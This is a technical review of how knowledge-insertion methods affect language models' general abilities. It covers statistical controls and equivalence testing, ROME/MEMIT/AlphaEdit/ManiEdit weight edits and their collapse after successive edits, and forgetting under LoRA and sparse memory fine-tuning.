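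Subtracting this from the observed losses gives the chance-adjusted forgetting, with negative results set to zero. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, and 10% of questions go from right to wrong. Lucky losses account for 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, but its formula yields 8%.)

The expected number of lucky gains is the same, so the correction lowers both counts equally and leaves the net change unchanged. In the protein example, with ten options per question, it would reduce the 33 assumed losses to about 31 and the 20 gains to about 18. The correction matters more for tests with two or four options.

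The method also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. After a small insertion they probably aren't, since a model that is unsure and picks C will tend to pick C again. For the protein model with an extended vocabulary and no training, the formula predicts about two losses and two gains from guessing in 350 questions, but there were none. So for small insertions the formula may subtract real losses along with chance ones, and rerunning the evaluation gives a better estimate of how many answers flip by chance.

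### Controls

Statistics can show that a score really fell, but finding the cause takes controls. Each of the following removes one alternative explanation.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | Tests the original model again | Noise in the evaluation |
| Each stage alone | Adds a new token, for example, but does not train it | Damage from another stage of the procedure |
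| Neutral text of equal length | Trains on the same amount of text without the concept, or puts such text in the prompt | The effect of extra training or a longer prompt |
| Unrelated concept | Inserts something else by the same method | The effect of inserting any concept at all |
| Random change of equal size | Adds a random vector, or changes the same weights at random by the same amount | The effect of any disturbance of that size |

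Rerunning an unchanged model measures the noise floor, the difference in scores that appears when nothing relevant has changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model with the same command twice, 1.3% of answers flipped. With different hardware or software, the share rose to as much as 2.8%. These flips come from rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers in varying order, which changes the last digits of the sum, and that tiny difference can change which word the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this floor by rerunning an uncompressed model with its test items in different orders and batch sizes.

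Randomness in the choice of words adds much more noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) sampled two answers from the same model to each of 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. On nine of the problems, one answer was right and the other wrong.

When the insertion involves training, measuring the noise requires repeating the training as well as the evaluation, because a second training run can produce a somewhat different model. Liu and colleagues trained the ESM3 copy twice with the same data in the same order, then scored how closely each run's predicted protein shapes matched the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores differed by up to 0.0123, so they treated any gap below 0.013 as noise. Three tokenizers that had seemed to rank third, fourth and fifth were then counted as tied. They warn that one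 repetition probably understates the noise. The 0.013 threshold also applies only to protein shapes and doesn't measure how much the MMLU-Pro score would vary between training runs.

The choice of data can matter as much as the procedure. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) examines image classifiers converted to 8-bit numbers, a process that uses a small sample of images to set the scale. Conversions that kept their accuracy still changed 2.4 to 4.1% of the classifiers' decisions, but two conversions based on different samples disagreed about as often. In an insertion study, the equivalent check is to write a second set of training examples for the same concept and see how much the results differ.

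In the protein study, testing each stage separately helped identify the source of the drop. Extending the vocabulary changed no answers before training, so the training must have caused the drop. For a new word embedding in a frozen model, the same control is to put the untrained word in the prompt.

However, the study has no control with neutral text. All seven copies reasoned more briefly, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training recipe rather than the protein tokens. The similarity shows that the choice of tokenizer mattered little, but all seven copies learned some set of protein tokens, so learning such tokens could still be the cause. A copy trained for equally long on the ordinary text alone would have distinguished between the two explanations.

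A sham insertion uses neutral text or an unrelated concept. If it causes the same loss as inserting the real concept, the concept's content did not cause the loss. The right test compares the two altered models directly, question by question, because a significant loss from the concept and a nonsignificant loss from the sham do not show that the content had an effect. The two losses could be 2.1 and 1.9 points.

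A random change is only a fair control if it matches the real one in size, and size can be hard to define. Liu and colleagues altered 30% of the 13-bit codes in strings from the DPLM-2 tokenizer. Flipping one bit in each altered code lowered the match with the protein's real shape by 0.019. Replacing the same number of codes with random ones lowered it by 0.347, 18 times as much. For a steering vector, a researcher would match the vector's length and the layer. For a weight edit, the random change should affect the same matrices and have the same overall magnitude. Several random draws are better than one, because a single draw may happen to be harmless.

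Finally, a study that finds no loss has to show that it could have found one. Kaplan included two modified models that he already knew to be worse, and the evaluation detected both. He also ran a method that provably leaves the distribution of the model's answers unchanged, so any measured difference had to come from faulty software or analysis. This check exposed two bugs during development. An insertion study can run the same check with a steering vector or weight change of size zero, which runs all the code without changing the model.

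The insertion also has to work, because one that the model barely learned will usually look harmless. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem in another experiment, where they changed the training objective to bring the model's wrong codes closer to the right ones. The distance of the errors, as a share of what random codes would give, only moved from 0.506 to 0.507. The protein scores stayed the same, but this couldn't show whether closer errors would help, so Liu and colleagues declared the run void under a rule they had written down beforehand.

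### When a study can claim that there was no loss

A small enough test will find "no significant difference" however much an insertion damages the model, so this result does not prove that the insertion is safe, although researchers often treat it as proof. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) states the rule that "a confidence interval containing 0 is not equivalence".

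An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two models differ by enough to matter, and the data must show otherwise. Before the experiment, the researcher sets a margin, which is the largest change that would not matter in practice. The models count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one against a loss beyond the margin and one against a gain beyond it. Kaplan used a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale, judging this to be the smallest difference of practical interest. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* uses a margin of 1 percentage point of accuracy.

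The test has three possible outcomes, as *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) sets out for robot control. The models are equivalent if the interval lies inside the margin, and different if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With the assumed 33 losses and 20 gains, the 90% interval for the protein model runs from −7.1 to −0.3 points, which is inconclusive for a margin of 2 points. If only losses matter, the researcher can ignore the upper end, but these figures would then support only the claim that the model lost no more than about 7 points.

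The margin has to be set before the results are seen, because afterwards one can always find a margin that fits them. Someone who saw the interval above could claim that the model was equivalent to the original "within 7.2 points". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds. They rule out larger effects but don't show that a loss of 7 points is acceptable. A margin set in advance can also be too generous, so the researcher should justify it by the size of loss that users would notice or that would undermine the experiment's conclusions.

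A stricter margin needs more data. If Liu and colleagues ran all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and 15% of the answers flipped, the 90% interval would extend about 0.6 points to each side of the measured change. With a margin of 1 point, a measured change under 0.4 points would then confirm equivalence. If the change were 3.7 points again, the whole interval would lie outside the margin, which would establish the loss.

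## Editing weights directly: from one fact to thousands

A single direct weight edit usually leaves benchmark scores unchanged. In experiments from 2024, however, models given tens or hundreds of successive edits lost general abilities and often stopped producing usable text. Methods from 2025 and 2026 seem to reduce this damage considerably, but most of the evidence comes from the researchers who designed them.

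### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute a change

The matrix W that ROME edits is the last one in the feed-forward block of a middle layer. With the vector Λ in ROME's formula written out, the change for a subject with key k and target value v is:

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The correction v − Wk is the difference between the value the edit needs and the value W gives now. The edit adds all of this correction to the output for the edited key k, and adds the share (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) of it to the output for any other key q. C is the average of qqᵀ over keys from ordinary text, so it measures how heavily such text uses each direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ moves the edit towards directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

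Suppose keys have only two components, and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This means ordinary text uses the first component much more than the second. If the key for "drosket" is (1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1/9, 1) and the denominator is 10/9. A harbour key of (1, 0) receives 10% of the drosket correction, compared with 50% if the formula left out C. But a key of (0, 1), which ordinary text rarely produces, receives 90%.

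For a batch of facts, MEMIT puts the new keys in the columns of K and the corrections in the columns of R. The change to one matrix is:

ΔW = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The number λ sets how much weight MEMIT gives to preserving the model's behavior on ordinary text. MEMIT balances this against storing the new facts, so it may not store every fact exactly. When it edits five consecutive layers, the first closes a fifth of the gap between the current and the desired result, the next closes a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. Each matrix therefore changes less than it would if it made the whole correction alone.

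AlphaEdit adds a projection that removes from the update every direction that the keys of preserved facts use beyond a set threshold. In the two-component example, it would remove the first component. The harbour key would then receive none of the drosket correction, without reducing what the drosket key receives. The projection leaves fewer directions for new facts, and AlphaEdit cannot write a fact whose key lies entirely in the removed directions. Liu and colleagues, who propose the rival method ManiEdit, argue that this restriction makes AlphaEdit's edits less effective.

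### What successive edits did to models in 2024

The main experiments used two datasets. COUNTERFACT contains false statements for the model to learn, while ZsRE contains questions with true answers. The format affects whether an insertion succeeds. After Gupta and colleagues inserted facts as answers to ZsRE questions, the model failed to produce about 70% of them when it had to complete a sentence instead.

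Gu and colleagues used ZsRE to edit GPT-2 XL and two Llama models with four methods. ROME lowered scores on the eight unrelated tasks unevenly, while a single edit with KN, which changes individual neurons associated with a fact, reduced all eight scores to nearly zero. MEND and MEMIT can write many facts in one operation, but scores still usually fell as the batch grew.

Gupta and colleagues gave models four random sequences of 1,000 COUNTERFACT edits and tested them about every ten edits. With ROME, the models at first slowly forgot facts inserted earlier and became worse at four classification tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all the inserted facts, fail every task and become unable to learn new facts by editing.

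MEMIT lasted longer. When 2,000 edits were made to GPT-J one at a time, sudden forgetting began after about 1,400. GPT-J's scores on the four tasks held up until then, but the smaller GPT-2 XL lost its ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested more methods and models on harder benchmarks. These are their scores for Llama2-7B after successive COUNTERFACT edits:

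| Edits | ROME, MMLU | ROME, GSM8K | MEMIT, MMLU | MEMIT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9% | 14.4% | 45.9% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 14.9% | 45.8% | 14.4% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 4.2% | 45.7% | 15.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 44.3% | 9.9% |
| 500 | | | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that most methods are safe for a few dozen edits at most. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET (a variant of MEMIT), the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

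One example shows an intermediate stage, in which the edited model still writes readable English but gets the answer wrong. The task is to total a program's downloads over three months, with 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The original Llama2-7B gave the correct total, 366. After 50 ROME edits it answered 9, and after 50 MEMIT edits it answered 306. The average mathematics score had not fallen after 50 MEMIT edits, so it did not reveal that this answer had changed from right to wrong.

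A destroyed model can appear to improve on some benchmarks. On ToxiGen, where a model classifies statements as toxic or not, Llama2-7B scored 42.8% before editing and 56.7% after 50 KN edits, although by then it could no longer answer anything on the other benchmarks. Several other destroyed models scored either 56.7% or 43.3%. These two scores add up to 100%, as they would if some models labeled every statement toxic and the others labeled every statement non-toxic.

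Li and colleagues also conclude from the Pythia family of models that larger models suffer less from editing, but their own results support this only weakly. After ten ROME edits, the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters kept its MMLU score of 25.5%, while the one with 12 billion fell from 26.2% to 2.6%. The smaller model did collapse on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, so editing damaged both. All the Pythia models scored close to 25% on MMLU before editing, which is what guessing would give, so this test could show whether they still answered but not whether they had lost knowledge. The MEMIT results for two of the models are also identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

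They also report that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly. But with ROME, the scores listed for Llama2's chat version match the base model's almost exactly, for example 27.00% and 27.01% on MMLU after 50 edits. After one edit, the chat model's mathematics score fell from 20.3% to 15.3%, which was also the base model's score after one edit. Both sets of results may well come from the base model. The MEMIT results do differ between versions, but they are mixed. After 100 edits, Llama2's mathematics score had fallen by a relative 9% in the chat version and 32% in the base version. However, Mistral's instruction-tuned version scored zero on MMLU after 100 edits, while the base version still scored 24.6%.

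### Collapse after a single edit

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that one edit can destroy a model. After they used ROME to insert into GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model could no longer write coherent text. To find out how common this was, they tried single edits from both datasets on three models, restoring the original weights after each one.

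Testing every edited model on a full set of benchmarks would have taken too long, so they used perplexity as an alarm. They computed it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 37 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely tokens. To test whether high perplexity signals worse performance on other tasks, Yang and colleagues produced 23 versions of each model, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000. Scores on those tasks fell as perplexity rose. In their search for collapses, they measured perplexity on only 50 sentences per edited model and counted any value above 1,000 as a collapse.

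ROME edits using false statements from the COUNTERFACT dataset caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b, with 107 different statements causing at least one collapse. ROME edits from ZsRE caused none in GPT-J. COUNTERFACT has 21,919 entries, so these collapses are rare and hardly affect an average over many single edits, but they are severe. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to over 184,000. The model's accuracy at supplying the last word of passages in the LAMBADA test fell from 61% to zero.

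Locality tests can miss such a collapse. GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score after an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, but its perplexity rose from its normal value of 68 to 6,275, and it scored 54.6% on PIQA, a commonsense test with two options per question. An edit that changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto failed the locality test but left perplexity at 68 and the PIQA score at 70.8%.

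The perplexity threshold of 1,000 detects collapse but misses serious losses short of that. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama2-7b's perplexity had risen from 37 to about 100, well below the threshold, but its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%. A developer who monitors perplexity should therefore investigate much smaller rises, and still needs other tests to find out what the model has lost.

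Gupta and colleagues found that the edits that suddenly destroyed their models also destroyed an unedited model. These edits moved the matrix about 400 times as far as normal edits did. The researchers called this a fundamental limitation of ROME, but two later papers by members of the same teams, *The Fall of ROME* and *Rebuilding ROME* (both 2024), attribute the collapse to a fault in the implementation.

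The formula for ΔW uses the same key k throughout, but ROME's code used two versions of it. One was an average over texts in which other words precede the subject, and the other was the key for the subject in the prompt alone. When both keys are the same, the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive. When they differ, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the change enormous. The two keys differ most when the subject is the first token of the prompt, because a model's activations there are unlike those at later positions. This fits Yang and colleagues' observation that the subject in most of the dangerous edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J was a single common word at the start of the prompt. Both later papers report that using the same kind of key throughout prevents the collapse.

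The fault can plausibly account for most of ROME's sudden failures in GPT-J. If 85 of 21,919 statements destroy this model, a random sequence will reach one after about 260 edits on average, within the range of 100 to 1,000 that Gupta and colleagues observed. The fault doesn't explain the slow decline before that point. Yang and colleagues made 107 ROME edits to Llama2-7b that excluded the dangerous statements. Perplexity barely changed, but scores on two question-answering tests still fell by about 7% in relative terms. The fault also doesn't explain the collapse after many MEMIT edits, because the edit that seemed to destroy the model at the end of a MEMIT sequence was harmless when made first.

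The two studies still disagree about how fast ROME damages Llama2-7b. Yang and colleagues found the model almost unharmed after 107 edits, but Li and colleagues, who did not exclude dangerous statements, found it useless after 100. Li's group also used a fixed random seed, so a harmful edit early in the sequence could have affected several of their models. Repeating their experiment with other sequences would show how much the result depends on the particular edits.

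### Why damage accumulates

After n edits, the total change in the output for an unrelated key is the sum of its shares of all n corrections. This total grows in proportion to n if the corrections point the same way, but only roughly with the square root of n if they point in random directions, because they partly cancel. In the two-component example, ten edits that each gave the harbour key 10% of a similar correction would together move its value by a whole correction.

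ROME's formula does not reverse this drift. It changes the current matrix as little as possible, and that matrix already contains the side effects of earlier edits, so each new edit tends to preserve them. According to Gupta and colleagues, the model collapses because the layers after the edited one stay the same, and the edited layer's output eventually becomes too different from what those layers learned to process.

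The matrix drifts further from its original values as edits accumulate. Gu and colleagues found that a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed 20% of the numbers in the matrix by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, the share was 73%, and the total absolute change was seven times as large as after one edit. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* that the matrix's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, grew by 317% with ROME and by 61% with MEMIT over a sequence of edits to GPT-2 XL. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the norm of the layers they examined by at most 0.27%.

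The comparison with fine-tuning overstates the difference somewhat. A matrix can change a lot while its norm stays the same, if some entries grow while others shrink. A small change can also be harmful. Yang and colleagues tested a form of fine-tuning that limits how far the weights may move. After 107 ordinary edits, it had raised Llama2-7b's perplexity to about 2,170, and the model could no longer answer any factual questions. So the size of the change cannot fully explain the damage, and its direction probably matters too.

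Reducing the change to the weights helps, which is better evidence that the change causes some of the damage. Gu and colleagues propose RECT, which keeps the 40% of entries in an update that change most relative to their original values and sets the rest to zero. With RECT, edited models kept over 94% of their editing performance and did better on most unrelated tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. Xu and colleagues instead confine the target value v to the components that matter most for the new fact. They report that this preserves more than 70% of general abilities during successive edits, which still leaves a substantial loss. Neither team had its remedy tested independently.

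### Conflicting results for MEND

MEND, which uses trained helper networks to compute each weight change, has produced the most contradictory results:

| Study | Model | Dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsueh and colleagues | GPT-J | ZsRE | Marked decline after 10 to 20 edits |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-J | COUNTERFACT | Sudden loss on unrelated tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama2-7b | COUNTERFACT | Close to guessing after 107 edits |
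| Li and colleagues | Llama2-7B | COUNTERFACT | No visible loss after 1,000 edits |

Different models or datasets could explain why Hsueh and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues, but not why Yang and colleagues do, since they used the same model, dataset and editing software as Li and colleagues. The paper by Li and colleagues is also inconsistent about MEND. One sentence lists it among the methods that cause significant degradation, while the tables and the rest of the text present it as one of the best at preserving abilities.

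The MEND edits in Li and colleagues' experiment probably had little or no lasting effect, which would explain why Llama2-7B's MMLU score barely changed, from 45.9% before editing to 45.7% after 1,000 edits, with no trend in between. This would happen if the software restored the original weights after each edit, or if the helper networks produced only tiny changes. Li and colleagues did not report whether the edited models remembered the new facts, so their results cannot rule out that the edits failed.

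There is also reason to expect MEND to fail over long sequences of edits, because its helper networks learn to compute changes for the original model, and the model becomes less like the original as edits accumulate. This reasoning and the three studies that found damage make it more likely that MEND degrades models quickly.

Findings on GRACE conflict in a similar way. GRACE leaves the original weights alone and stores each edit in an added component, which replaces a layer's output when the input resembles a stored edit. Hsueh and colleagues found no change on unrelated tasks after 40 edits from ZsRE, whereas Li and colleagues found scores of zero after 100 edits from COUNTERFACT. Hsueh and colleagues suggest that their test questions were too unlike the stored edits to trigger any of them. Li and colleagues' model may have retrieved stored edits where they did not belong if it used a looser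 threshold for similarity, or if COUNTERFACT's sentences to complete resemble more kinds of input than ZsRE's questions do.

Both conflicts would be easier to resolve if the studies had reported insertion success next to general ability. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 107 dangerous edits to GPT-2 XL, only 23 worked, so the low final perplexity of 73 doesn't show that MEMIT protected the model.

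### Whether all abilities decline together

Li and colleagues' figures show that editing harms some abilities more than others in models that still work, although they conclude that it affects different abilities roughly equally. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B had lost 3% of its MMLU score, 9% of its score on commonsense questions and 32% of its score in mathematics. Allowing for guessing narrows the gaps but does not close them. The loss in accuracy above chance was about 8% on MMLU and 14% on the commonsense questions, which have five options each.

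Yang and colleagues found even larger differences after 107 ordinary MEMIT edits to the same model:

| Test | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two options) | 78.5% | 70.7% | −10% |
| HellaSwag (four options) | 57.1% | 47.5% | −17% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.1% | 49.2% | −28% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (answers from a text) | 20.4 | 6.9 | −66% |
| Natural Questions (free answers) | 18.6% | 1.2% | −94% |

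Scores fell least on the multiple-choice tests, partly because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Counting only the part of the score above chance, the losses were 27% on PIQA and 30% on HellaSwag, about the same as on LAMBADA. Scores on the two question-answering tests still fell far more. These tests require an exact answer, so a small disturbance can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

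Separating partial damage from collapse makes the studies easier to reconcile. A collapsed model scores near zero on every test that requires a usable answer, so the losses look uniform. In partly damaged models, the losses depend on the ability and the test format, much as *CapTrack* found for models after legal and medical training. Li and colleagues edited many of their models until they collapsed, and when curves all end at zero, earlier differences between them can be easy to miss.

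### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to choose less harmful directions for the change. ManiEdit, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, inserts long texts one after another. For a long text, a method has to choose the tokens whose keys it will edit. Liu and colleagues prove a formula that helps with this choice:

smallest disturbance = ‖v − Wk‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The disturbance is the average squared change in the matrix's output for ordinary text. The denominator, which Liu and colleagues call the leverage of the key, also appears in ROME's formula. It is large when the key uses directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Doubling the leverage halves the disturbance, so ManiEdit divides the text at tokens with high leverage and edits the keys there.

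ManiEdit also protects ordinary text and earlier edits in different ways. For ordinary text, it penalises changes in each direction in proportion to how heavily the text uses that direction. This leaves more room for new facts than AlphaEdit, which blocks changes in the directions that preserved facts use heavily. For earlier edits, ManiEdit uses a projection, updated after every edit, that steers new changes away from all the keys it has already edited. This protection is only approximate, because the penalty for ordinary text also shapes the final update and can turn it back towards those keys.

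After 500 edits with ManiEdit, the two models tested scored within 1 to 2% of their original results on most of six unrelated tasks. With every other method in the comparison, the models collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. ManiEdit also inserted the texts more successfully, so weaker editing doesn't explain why it preserved the models better.

This suggests that collapse after a few hundred edits is not inevitable, but Liu and colleagues ran both their own method and the competing ones, and a method's settings can strongly affect how much damage it does. Inserting a long text also requires changes at several keys, so the point at which the competing methods collapsed can't be compared directly with the 1,400 single-fact edits that MEMIT made in GPT-J without collapse. The main evidence on general ability comes from short classification tasks. Yang and colleagues found the largest losses in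 free-form answers to factual questions, so a test of that kind would be harder for ManiEdit.

FABLE's single-edit tests, from April 2026, don't independently check performance over long sequences of edits. MedKIT compares AlphaEdit and MEMIT with other kinds of methods on medical updates.

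## Fine-tuning on new facts: how much a model can absorb

Fine-tuning can teach a language model thousands of new facts, even when it trains very few parameters, but the model's other abilities can suffer after only ten. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. The model recalled at least 98% of them in every case, but its MMLU score fell by 6 points after ten facts and by 10 points after 3,000.

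### A very small adapter

Written as a formula, LoRA changes a matrix W₀ to:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. Pletenev and colleagues used a rank of 1, so B was a single column and A a single row. They trained a separate B and A for each of the three feed-forward matrices in every layer. This came to about 1.8 million trained numbers in a model with 8 billion.

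For an input q, the matrix's output changes by B(Aq). With rank 1, Aq is a single number, so every input shifts the output along the same direction B, and only the amount differs. ROME's edits are also a column times a row, but ROME calculates its row to avoid the directions that ordinary text uses most. Gradient descent instead adjusts A and B only to make the training answers more probable, and this objective does nothing to protect the model's other answers.

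### Facts gained and lost

The researchers generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and asked the model each question with ten different prompts. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer (14,373 facts), highly known if it always did (2,732), and maybe known if it sometimes did (3,931). They drew the training facts at random from the unknown ones.

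After training, they asked all the questions again. A fact that moved up a category counted as gained, and one that moved down counted as lost.

| New facts | Recalled | Gained | Lost | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 2.1% | 24.5% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 98% | 6.7% | 17.2% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
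| 500 | 100% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 57.9% | 29.4% |

The gains at 3,000 facts seem to include the facts in the training data. Between 500 and 3,000 facts, the gains rise by 12.6 points, and the 2,500 additional training facts make up 11.9% of all the questions. The gains are almost as large as the losses when these facts are counted, but without them the losses are nearly three times the gains. Many losses were partial. After training on ten facts, 409 of the 2,732 highly known facts had become unknown, and most of the other losses must have been smaller drops in how reliably the model knew a fact, or losses of facts it had known only some of the time.

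Some changes counted as losses may not be losses, because the scoring checks whether the model's reply contains a listed answer. When the model was asked where the cinematographer Amir Mokri was born, its answer changed from "Iran" before training to "Tehran" afterwards, and the researchers list this as a loss.

Ten facts did more damage than 50 or 100. Ten passes through so few examples amounted to only ten training steps, all on the same ten questions. The model then began to repeat a few answers. Its most frequent answer, "Alençon", came up 9,393 times, compared with 661 for the original model's most frequent answer, and the number of different answers fell by half. Mistral-7B also did much worse on TruthfulQA after ten facts than after one and recovered slightly at 100, so the pattern is not unique to Llama.

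TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. In the version shown here, the model picks the one true answer from several options. Most of the drop had already happened after ten facts. The original Llama declined to answer about 15% of the DBpedia questions, but after ten facts it declined none, probably because every training example had a definite answer. A user would then get a confident wrong answer where the original model said it had found no information.

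Pletenev and colleagues also ran other reasoning tests after fine-tuning the model on one fact and on ten. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, an easy science test, was 79.7% after one fact and 72.5% after ten. Accuracy on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, was 32.1% after one fact and 32.7% after ten. LogiQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and a floor effect could hide a loss.

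These experiments lack a sham insertion, such as training the same adapter on ten facts that Llama already knew.

### Adding known facts or paraphrases

The researchers tried two ways to reduce the damage. For each new fact, they added either one or ten facts that the model already knew, which is a form of replay, or one or ten paraphrases of the question. With 3,000 new facts, the results were:

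| Added per new fact | Recalled | Lost | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 23.5% | 57.9% | 29.4% |
| 1 known fact | 92% | 20.2% | 62.3% | 25.7% |
| 10 known facts | 48% | 14.9% | 55.4% | 26.3% |
| 1 paraphrase | 97% | 23.0% | 60.5% | 31.9% |
| 10 paraphrases | 99% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.5% |

Pletenev and colleagues call training with known facts a winning strategy because it gave the most gains and the fewest losses. However, the model with the lowest loss in the table learned only 48% of the new facts, so it can't be compared fairly with models that learned more. Training with one known fact per new fact allows a fairer comparison because the model still learned 92% of the new facts. This mix reduced the losses and raised the MMLU score by 4 points, but it lowered the TruthfulQA score.

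Adding ten paraphrases per fact raised the TruthfulQA score by a point but lowered MMLU accuracy to 44.1%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model had lost more than half of its original accuracy above chance. Using only one of the two benchmarks would lead to choosing the wrong mixture.

More training probably explains part of the MMLU loss. Ten additions per fact make the training set eleven times larger, and the number of passes through the data stayed the same. With 500 new facts, adding ten known facts or ten paraphrases per new fact did almost equal harm, lowering MMLU from 64.9% to 55.4% and 56.6% respectively. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because those runs used 5,500 examples, while the runs with 3,000 facts and one addition each used 6,000 and still scored above 60%.

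### Training only a few memory slots

LoRA trains few parameters, but its additions act on every input. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested a method that changes parameters the model doesn't use for most inputs. They taught models with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 quiz facts from TriviaQA, one at a time and each in many paraphrases. They then tested the models on other factual questions, from Natural Questions, and scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

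F1 on Natural Questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% after LoRA and by 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three methods were about equally good at teaching the new facts. These percentages are relative to low starting scores. The models for full fine-tuning and LoRA started at about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they lost roughly 0.12 and 0.10. The model for sparse memory fine-tuning had a different architecture and started somewhat higher.

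That architecture replaces the feed-forward block of one middle layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a key and a value. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys match best, 32 for each of four lookups, and adds up their values with weights sᵢ:

y = Σ sᵢvᵢ (over the retrieved slots)

Suppose training changes the values in a few slots only. For any other token, the change in this sum is:

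Δy = Σ sᵢΔvᵢ (over the slots that are both retrieved and changed)

If the token retrieves none of the changed slots, the sum stays exactly the same. Every token passes through all of an ordinary feed-forward matrix, so editing that matrix can change the output for any token.

Lin and colleagues changed 500 slots per fact. If tokens retrieved slots at random, only about 6% of tokens would encounter even one of these. The overlap grows as more facts change more slots, and retrieval is far from random, since some slots help with grammar or other general tasks and nearly every text uses them. The method therefore ranks the slots by a score borrowed from document search:

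score = (share of this batch's retrievals) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample (1,000 in the main experiments), and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that every batch uses scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For a slot that only nine batches use, the logarithm is 4.6. Training changes the slots with the highest scores, which the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. This idea is similar to ROME's.

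Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers ranked slots only by how often the new text used them, the model learned about as much but forgot more. When they fine-tuned all the weights of the memory model, it forgot far more. So the memory layer alone doesn't protect the model from forgetting, and the choice of slots matters.

Lin and colleagues chose the best optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for each method, but they report that the sparse method also forgot less when all three used the same one. A more practical limitation was that the model needed a memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished training and again finds little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damages mathematical reasoning.

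### Does LoRA forget less only because it learns less?

Lin and colleagues expected LoRA to be a strong competitor because of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). After instruction tuning on code, a model scored 0.414 on tests of its earlier abilities with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA. After tuning on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 with full fine-tuning and 0.567 with LoRA at a high rank.

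LoRA also learned less, so its advantage may merely be a result of weaker training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and by only 0.6 with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model finished with the higher average accuracy over the tasks, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA had evidently learned much less.

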